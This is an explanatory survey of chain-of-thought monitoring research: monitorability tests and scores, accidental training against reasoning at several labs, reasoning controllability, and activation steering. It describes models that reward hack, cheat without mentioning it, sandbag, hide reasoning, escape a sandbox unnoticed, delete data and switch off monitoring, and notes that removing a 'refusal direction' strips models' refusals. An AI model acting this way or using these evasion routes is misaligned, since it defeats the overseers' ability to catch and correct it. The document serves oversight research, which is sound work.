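| Kind of test | What the experimenters know | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They added a hint or another cue, and they know how the answers changed | Whether the cue influenced the answer |
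| Process | The few valid ways to solve the problem, which experts have listed | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | A measurable fact about the output, such as whether the code cheats | Whether that fact holds for this output |

Intervention tests developed from the planted hints used in faithfulness research. Chen and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint, while OpenAI tests whether a monitor can use any evidence in the chain to tell that the hint made a difference.

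The score is called g-mean², because it is the square of a geometric mean. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) puts it, that comes to a simple product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The score is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positive cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the true negative rate (TNR), the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the runs with cheating and clears 80% of the honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its TNR is 0, and one that flags nothing scores 0 because its TPR is 0. A monitor that decides by coin flip scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, because if only 2% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

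A developer can't tell from a g-mean² of 0.72 whether the monitor is good enough to use. If 100 of 100,000 runs involve real misbehaviour, a monitor with the rates above catches 90 of them and raises 19,980 false alarms, so only about one flag in 223 is real. If the two rates are swapped, the score stays the same, but the monitor catches 80 and raises 9,990 false alarms. Which monitor is better depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues point out that a high rate of false alarms can be tolerable when a flag only makes the model try again, which takes little compute. It would be impractical if a person had to investigate each flag.

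Intervention tests also can't show which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model chooses option B in 30% of attempts without a hint and 50% with one. Some of the attempts in that 50% would have chosen B anyway, but nobody can tell which, because the same attempt can't be run both ways. In 100 attempts with the hint, the hint caused at least 20 of the 50 B answers, and it could have caused all 50 if it also turned other attempts away from B. A monitor that flags 20 of the 50 might therefore have found every real case or well under half of them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) formally defines the monitor's target as an outcome that wouldn't have occurred without the intervention, and shows that the observed rates can only put bounds on the monitor's performance. That definition excludes cases in which a hint affects the reasoning but not the answer, though a developer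 might well want to know about those.

### Reading the reasoning or the actions

OpenAI published the suite in December 2025 and found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The chain-of-thought monitors also improved more when given extra time to think, which is encouraging for overseeing a strong model with a weaker one. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can spot reasoning about pleasing the user.

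Reading the chain of thought helps more with some kinds of misbehaviour than others. If an agent deletes a database, the deletion is visible in its actions. But an agent that deliberately does badly on a test may produce the same output as one that can't do any better, and then a monitor could distinguish them only by their reasoning.

OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped the monitor, particularly when the model had written little the first time, and asking repeatedly helped more. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought, apparently because the reasoning revealed more than the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few questions.

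### Small models that think for longer

Chains of thought became easier to monitor as they got longer. This matters when developers choose between a large model that writes a short chain of thought and a smaller model that reaches the same performance by writing a longer one. The large model does more computation per token in its activations, so less of its reasoning should appear in the text.

To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding problems. It then ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared their monitorability at equal scores on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and a set of programming contests. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort, and its behaviour was easier to monitor. However,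 the smaller model needs more computation to match the larger one, or performs slightly worse with the same computation. OpenAI calls this the monitorability tax, and suggests that developers may need to accept it when the stakes are high.

The evidence for the trade is weak in places. OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized one fell far from the trend. The capability tests resembled the training problems, so the monitorability tax might be larger on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left out waiting time, and customers may not want to wait for a small model to finish a long chain of thought.

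### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra, with some newer tests added and GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths, though the gap narrowed as chains got longer. It also did worse on Astra when it had full access to both reasoning and actions, but better when it saw only actions and outputs.

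Astra and Sol can differ because Astra writes less or because what it writes is less informative. Comparing chains of equal length helps separate these explanations. The table compares Astra with Sol for a monitor that reads only the chain. A dash means OpenAI doesn't give a result. The comparison of short chains leaves out empty ones.

| Test | Short chains of equal length | Long chains of equal length |
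|---|---|---|
| Health questions with missing evidence | No worse | Gap largely gone |
| ShadeArena (a secret side task) | Slightly worse | Gap largely gone |
| Impossible coding tasks | Worse | Gap largely gone |
| Health questions with a patient's opinion | – | Worse |
| Destructive actions | – | Worse |

So most of the decline comes from Astra writing short chains or none at all. The difference is especially large at medium effort because Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's there. In the last two rows, however, the added cue changes Astra's answers while the reasons in its chain look independent of the cue. Sycophancy towards a patient with a wrong idea about their illness is an ordinary risk, and having the model write more doesn't fix it.

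Astra's better scores for reading actions are partly real. In the test with patients' opinions, and in one with encoded hints, its final answers acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did. In ShadeArena, however, Astra scored better because it hid its actions less skilfully, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide them. In a test about asking for the user's consent, Sol's lower score came mainly from two cases that the monitor missed. OpenAI says that Sol's long chains of thought confused the monitor in those cases, which is puzzling because the monitor isn't supposed to see them.

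A general weakness of the suite is that its results can depend on very few cases. OpenAI reports an outcome-property result if it has at least three positive cases, and with only three, the true positive rate can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. For interventions, it requires a detectable effect in at least 10% of instances. As models become better behaved, fewer tests will produce enough misbehaviour to score. Tests of harmless properties would still work, but nobody knows how well they predict what happens when a model misbehaves.

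Nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything in the runs that produced all these results. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

### How OpenAI and its critics read the decline

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to Astra having less need and less tendency to write out its reasoning. Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes: models can do more without writing, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and their reasoning is now mixed with messages to people, tools and other AIs, many of which the developer has to supervise.

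OpenAI released Astra anyway. The company regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and it found Astra better aligned than Sol in its tests. When the two models continued 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks in simulation, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI also says it won't accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations. It gives no figure for the limit.

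Critics object that this is partly circular, because a monitor supplied those flags, and a model that is harder to monitor will get fewer of them even if it behaves no better. The objection is weaker for serious flags, which were mostly for actions such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off monitoring. A monitor can see these without reading the model's reasoning, and Astra's actions were if anything easier to read than Sol's. The objection is stronger for milder flags, which also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. The categories that shrank include deception and concealed uncertainty, which a monitor often can't see without informative reasoning, so that part of the drop is much weaker evidence of better behavior.

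OpenAI warns that it would soon have much less confidence in its monitoring if similar declines continue. Critics reply that it should already have less confidence, and OpenAI's own figures seem to support them, at least for monitors that read only the chain of thought. Some critics also suspect that Astra writes least where its reasoning would look worst. The test results are compatible with this, but they would look much the same if the tests where Astra writes least simply required little reasoning.

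In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise these systems. He is stricter than Korbak and colleagues, whose 2025 position paper would let a developer weigh capability against monitorability.

### AISI's reports

AISI published two reports on the subject in 2026. In the May report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. They expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported measurements from pre-release tests of new models, and AISI presented the findings to a wider audience in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

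AISI mostly measures the properties that monitoring depends on, such as how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and whether it can leave a given subject out of its written reasoning when told to. Recent models are better at both. According to 凤凰网科技, they still have difficulty keeping a subject out over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave subjects out without being told to.

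AISI's sandbox test measures detection directly, with a monitor that reads only actions. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT. Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of the time, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The 45% therefore measures what the model can do when it tries, and is only weak evidence of how often it would try.

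Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on actions instead when the reasoning stops being informative. OpenAI found Astra's actions easier to read than Sol's, but in AISI's sandbox the trend for other models was toward actions that were harder to read.

AISI found capabilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it ran out of time for tests on agents and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall. This evidence is narrower than some commentary suggests. In December, AISI still considered monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

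### Who can read the chain

Most people who use Astra see only a summary of its chain of thought. OpenAI has shown users summaries and withheld the original text since its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the main reason was to avoid pressure to supervise the chain of thought. If customers and journalists could read all of it, the company would want to train the model to make it presentable, which could make it less informative about what the model was doing. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on the text.

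The position paper describes the same danger but also a benefit, that users can notice and report problems. It makes no recommendation about whether to show users the reasoning. Developers of open-weight models don't have this choice, since anyone who runs one can read everything it writes.

Hiding a model's chain of thought makes it difficult for outsiders to check a developer's claims. When OpenAI compared its models with other companies' in 2025, it could include only three whose full chains were available. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read the chains of a near-final Astra for two of its three days of testing. It couldn't read those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

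A summary is a poor substitute for the full chain of thought because it can omit things the chain includes, in addition to anything the chain itself left out. AISI had intended to use summaries to monitor models during its own cyber tests, but found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

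## How training changes what models write in their reasoning

When reinforcement learning rewards only the outcome, a model can write whatever helps it in its chain of thought. Suppose a coding agent can't write a working program, so it writes down a plan to return the five answers that the tests expect, and then does that. The attempt scores well, and training gives the model no direct incentive to leave the plan out of its reasoning.

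Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests, and the developer adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and subtracts 1 point for any talk of cheating. An honest attempt that passes one time in five earns 0.2 points on average, cheating openly earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. The developer wanted an honest model, but training now rewards silent cheating the most. Silent cheating may also be easier to learn, because the model only has to leave out a sentence, whereas it may not be able to solve the task honestly.

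OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o could read the chain of thought of a newer, stronger reasoning model and catch it cheating on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much worse when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. In 2025, the researchers added GPT-4o's verdict to the model's reward, and the model learned to cheat without writing down its intention. OpenAI has had a policy against grading chains of thought in training ever since, according to its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*.

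### A penalty that reached the chain by mistake

Google ran into the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

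Over the training run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the chains of thought, while solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the chain of thought rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and open ones falling from about 89 to 80. The hacking vocabulary shrank by far more than the one-tenth fall in open hacks, so the model had probably also begun to use milder words for the hacks it still mentioned.

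In a comparable Google run where the scoring no longer had access to the chain, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, rather than something else about reinforcement learning, though the comparison covers only two runs.

### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered office work, graphical interface use, and a small set of science and maths problems. In some cases the reward came from a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would like them. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

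Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning much, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one reassuring check, the model did just as well on maths problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't hiding a code in its choice of words there. However, the check doesn't detect omissions, which are the effect one would expect from a penalty on the text.

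Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's chains of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's chains were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research argues that the large error should have been easy to find by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance that 100 samples include none is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have only about a 1% chance of finding the 0.01% error. A better test for rare errors is to change only the chain of thought in an attempt and see whether the reward changes, which a program can do for a very large number of attempts.

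In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI then built an automated system to check for it, and found that graders had read the chains during some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini models. OpenAI found no clear drop in how well the chains could be monitored, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

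Redwood Research had seen a draft and mostly agreed. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Access to the chain of thought hardly changed the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability.

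The rest of the concern is about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only for those mentions, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in every million, too few to show up in the average score. The training run may still have been large enough for the model to learn to drop the subject. Its monitorability score wouldn't change, because the tests behind it don't cover such statements. Redwood Research thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed statements of this kind. The model's harmful actions might still be easy to catch, but its developers would have lost a warning about its aims.

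The Google run doesn't establish how much damage these accidents did, because its penalty directly targeted what the model was writing about, whereas the other companies' graders mostly served other purposes and were given the chain of thought by accident.

### Pressure from the answer and from earlier models

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training can change a model's chain of thought even when graders see only the output. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may generalise this to its chains. And since each token depends on the text before it, a safe-looking chain may make a safe answer more likely, so training can reinforce both. In the paper, two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

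Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. He suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer, so what it learns about one carries over to the other. He doesn't think the accidental grading is the main cause.

A model can also pick up reasoning habits from earlier models' transcripts. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer can therefore stop grading chains of thought and still get a model that learned from chains that were graded.

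Dhoot tested four public versions of the open model OLMo-3 to find out how each stage of training changes what the model writes in its reasoning. Each version answered each of 100 questions 20 times, with a wrong answer planted as a hint in the question's metadata. When an attempt followed the hint, a judge checked whether its chain of thought admitted doing so.

After fine-tuning on examples, the model followed the hint most often, but its reasoning concealed the hint's influence least often, in 43% of those cases. Training on pairs of responses, with one marked as preferred, then raised concealment above 50%. Many chains now changed a constant or dropped a minus sign without explanation to reach the hinted answer. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, made the model slightly less likely to follow the hint and barely changed the rate of concealment.

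A reward for responses that look better could well teach a model to produce working that looks right. But Dhoot studied a single family of models, and the experiment doesn't isolate what in the preference data made the difference. (The pretrained version concealed most of all, but only because its chains were empty, came after the answer or went round in circles.)

### CoT controllability

Training can change both what a model tends to write in its chain of thought (CoT) and how well it can follow instructions about what to write there. CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow such instructions and still solve the task. A highly controllable model could, in principle, leave a subject out of its chain of thought while still working on that subject.

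In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test called CoT-Control. It has over 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought. The model might have to avoid certain words it would likely use for that problem, write only in lower case, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

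The 13 reasoning models in the study did badly, and the leading ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction, and they often noted in their chain of thought that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than smaller ones. Scores fell when models reasoned for longer and when they were trained with reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model's score dropped by more than a factor of ten over one such training run on maths problems.

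Part of the effect of length is probably that longer chains have more sentences that could break the rule. If each sentence independently has a 99% chance of obeying it, a chain of 20 sentences has an 82% chance of complying throughout, and a chain of 200 has only a 13% chance. Comparisons between models are therefore much more informative when their chains are about equally long.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra did far better in such a comparison, scoring 60.9% on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, against 16.1% and 1.7% for two earlier models. Astra tends to write short chains, but that can't explain such a large gap among chains of similar length. Astra may not have been the first model with this ability. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain better than any current model, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

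In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. This is compatible with the OLMo result because the training differed. The OLMo run started from a pretrained model and rewarded only correct maths, so the model could lose the ability to follow style instructions without losing reward. Its chains of thought may also have grown longer. Companies train their models on a much wider mix of tasks, many of which reward following instructions. If a model treats its reasoning and its answer as much the same kind of text, it could apply that skill to both. Model-generated data may have a similar effect by giving the new model a lot of tidy reasoning to imitate.

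Those explanations are partly guesswork, but it seems clear that the amount of reinforcement learning doesn't determine controllability by itself. The March result is therefore no reason to expect further training to keep controllability low.

A high score also isn't evidence that a model hides anything. OpenAI admits that following an instruction to write in lower case is only a stand-in for whether a model with bad aims of its own could disguise its reasoning. By Google's account, Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Developers could once rely on models being bad at this, but with the newest models they have to rely more on the models not being inclined to do it.

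### Gains that depend on the data

Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes unintentionally makes chains of thought easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong and colleagues tested how far this holds by training two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on problems whose answers a program can check. They rewarded only correctness and format. They measured monitorability with g-mean², the score from OpenAI's suite, mostly on questions with planted hints.

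| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Each early gain is the best result from several points in training, so chance inflates it somewhat. Still, the choice of data matters. Training the larger model only on science made it slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder on code. The best results came from training on the other domains first and then on instruction following. Training on very hard problems brought almost no gain, and models that became more capable did not reliably become easier to monitor.

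Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gains. They found that the gains came with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, but the answers didn't depend more on the chain. The models may have mentioned hints more often simply because they attended more to the text that contained them. That helps a monitor find hints, but it might do little to help it find a plan that the model came up with itself.

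Practice in following instructions made chains more informative in this study, but it is also a likely source of controllability. A developer who uses such data to make chains easier to monitor could also give the model better control over what it writes in them.

### Rewarding chains that predict the output

A developer could instead deliberately reward informative chains. The obvious method is to reward the model whenever a monitor reading its chain reaches the right verdict. Earlier attempts at this brought limited and inconsistent gains, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). A right-or-wrong signal gives the model little information about how to change its chain, and the developer must also know in advance what to look for.

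Their alternative needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples of misbehaviour. It rewards a chain for carrying information about the output that follows it. In the language of information theory, the aim is to increase the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which is how much reading the chain Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already has the prompt X. The model makes n attempts at the same prompt, each with its own chain and output. The reward for attempt i is

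$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

Here p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability the model assigns to output i given the prompt and chain j, and L<sub>i</sub> is the length of output i in tokens. The numerator measures how well the output fits its own chain, and the denominator measures how well it fits the group's chains on average.

For example, suppose there are four attempts and the output is one token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others, the average is 0.25 and the reward is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If all four chains are so vague that the output has a probability of 0.25 after each, the reward is 0. A chain such as "I'll simplify the function and run the tests again" gets a low reward because it could come before either honest code or a list of stored answers, while a chain that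 mentions the stored answers gets a higher one.

A model could also raise this reward by inventing a private code, such as starting with "Let me see" whenever it is about to cheat. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model's outputs after a given chain can drift from what the original model would have produced after it. If "Let me see" did not predict cheating in the original model, a model that starts using it as a signal for cheating incurs a penalty. They also cap the rewards of the most informative quarter of chains in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

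The hardest test began with a small coding model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor. Separate tests that the model hadn't seen showed which programs really worked.

| Training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that really pass | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the evasive model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer chains | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
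| Information reward, no limit on drift | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, not from the monitor catching more, even though nothing in the reward depends on whether the code works. This seems to have happened because the evasive model could already write correct code after a suitable chain, and the new training made such chains more common. Chains that lead clearly to one program may be more likely to contain a worked-out solution. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

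Another test used a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned, only from reading invented documents, to deny product defects to customers and not to mention this in its reasoning. The training being tested cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases and raised the share of denials that a monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. The denial rate was still far above that of the original model, which had denied defects in under 1% of cases.

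The method also recovers some of what a model leaves out when developers train it to reason briefly. On graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings, but the loss had been only about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. On undamaged models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the chain of thought. For one monitor, the average of the two detection rates on a set of harmful requests rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the chains became shorter.

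These gains would be worthless if they came from copying the answer into the chain, which is the simplest way to make a chain predict it. Anwar and colleagues removed the copied answers and found that monitorability hardly changed. A more basic limitation is that the formula rewards a chain for indicating *what* the model will do, not why. "The answer is C, by symmetry" predicts C just as well as "The answer is C, because the metadata lists C". The method should therefore help more against hidden cheating, which is a property of the output, than against hidden reasons for an ordinary answer.

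*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that monitoring requires some mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, but that this isn't sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract the information or may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Anwar and colleagues haven't established whether their gains in monitorability survive further training or a model's active attempts at evasion, particularly as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

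## How activation steering works

Unlike training, activation steering changes what a model writes without changing its weights. It adds a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs. This vector is a direction in activation space that should push the output towards some behaviour or topic.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Suppose a researcher wants to steer a model's corrigibility, meaning how willing it is to let people change it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions for this. One tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. The method has four steps:

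1. Write pairs of prompts with the same question but different final letters, one for the corrigible answer and one for its opposite.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activation at one layer, at the position of the letter.
3. Average the activations from the corrigible prompts, average the others, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Run the model on a new prompt and add the resulting vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at that layer.

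In symbols,

$$v = \text{mean}(a^{+}) - \text{mean}(a^{-}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the recorded activations from the two sets, h is the activation on the new prompt and α is the strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

The subtraction cancels whatever the paired prompts share, such as topic and format. It keeps every consistent difference between them, including any the researcher didn't want. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by answer letter. If "yes" were always option A, the vector would therefore partly be a direction for the letter A. Varying which letter goes with which answer removes most of the letter's effect on the vector.

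### The arithmetic in three dimensions

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Say the corrigible prompts have a mean activation of (3, 1, 2) and the others a mean of (1, 1, 0). Then v = (2, 0, 2). The middle number is the same in both means, so steering won't touch it. If the activation on a new prompt is h = (0, 4, 1) and the strength is one half,

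$$h' = (0, 4, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2, 0, 2) = (1, 4, 2)$$

The dot product with v (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) measures how far an activation lies along the direction. It is 10 for the corrigible mean and 2 for both the other mean and h. Steering raises the value for h to 6, halfway between the two groups. A strength of α = 1 would raise it to 10, since adding v at its original length moves an activation by the whole distance between the groups.

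An experimenter can also remove the direction altogether:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

Here h · v = 2 and v · v = 8, so the formula subtracts a quarter of v and leaves (−0.5, 4, 0.5), whose dot product with v is 0. Subtracting half of v would give (−1, 4, 0), with a dot product of −2. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, while the amount that removal takes away depends on the activation's component along v. Removal doesn't make the model neutral, because even the uncorrigible prompts in this example have an average dot product of 2, so an activation at 0 is outside the range between the two groups.

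The best-known use of removal is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of each of 13 open-weight chat models. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. The team removed the direction at every layer and token because a later layer could otherwise add it back.

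### Layer, position and strength

In the earliest layers, activations mostly reflect individual tokens, and the model may not yet have computed anything as abstract as corrigibility. In the last layers, little computation is left for the vector to influence. Researchers therefore usually try many layers and keep the one with the largest effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 because a probe already works well there and half the layers remain.

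The best layer depends on the model. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects at layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested the same method on four models of similar size, across seven behaviours. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the layers in two Llama models and one from Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through in Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

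The researcher also has to choose the tokens at which to record activations and the tokens at which to add the vector. A multiple-choice letter is a convenient place to record because it commits the model to one answer. For something the model does throughout a response, such as lying, it makes more sense to record at every token. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector only at tokens after the prompt. If the vector also acts on the prompt, it may change how the model processes the question, and the researcher can't easily distinguish that from a change in how the model answers.

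Strength is the hardest of these to compare between studies, because the typical size of an activation varies with the layer and the model. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. In the example, half of v has a length of about 1.4 and h has a length of about 4.1, so the added vector is about a third as long as h, which is already quite a large addition.

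When α is too large, the model stops being useful. With α = 50, h becomes (100, 4, 101). Transformers rescale the residual stream before each part of a layer uses it, and scaling this vector back to its original length gives roughly (2.9, 0.1, 2.9). The middle number, which made up most of h, is now close to zero, so whatever it encoded about the prompt is very faint. The later layers also receive an input unlike any they received in training.

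Several studies have found that strong steering damages a model's output. Panickssery and colleagues limited the steering strength after larger values produced visibly worse text. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 directions in Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, scores on the MMLU exam held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

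Raj looked for the strongest push that would cost no more than a set number of percentage points on any of three benchmarks, judged conservatively. With a limit of 1 point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer at all. With a limit of 3 points, that was true in only one case. But a limit protects only what it measures. At the strengths that passed the 3-point test, accuracy on grade-school maths, which was not among the three benchmarks, fell by 10.24 points on average. (The maths test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.)

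### The assumption that concepts are directions

Steering depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space. If this is true of corrigibility, the same steering vector v should work on prompts about slang, shutdown and retraining.

A model represents far more concepts than its activations have numbers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain this by combining the linear representation hypothesis with a second hypothesis, called superposition, which holds that models store concepts along directions that are almost at right angles. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of these directions. Because the angles are not exactly right angles, a strong push along one concept also gives a weak push along many others. For example, if two directions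 of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, adding 10 units of one also adds 1 unit of the other.

Language models represent some concepts in more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday on this circle points in a quite different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector represents "one day later". A behaviour may also involve several directions, in which case a difference of means captures only part of it.

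The hypothesis is an approximation, even for behaviours that have a usable direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering results vary with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding that a steering vector can have the opposite effect on some inputs.

### From one pair of prompts to persona vectors

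Researchers were changing activations to control text by 2020, but the early methods needed a separately trained classifier or a fresh optimisation for each vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's could be enough to produce a vector. Their method, activation addition, uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds the difference to the activations near the start of a new prompt. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when it wasn't steered, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when the love vector was added.

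Researchers made a steering vector from the word "weddings" and a blank. When they added it at the best layer, over 90% of the model's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. On a test of toxic language, steering with a vector made from "love" and "hate" cut the average toxicity of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but made the text less fluent.

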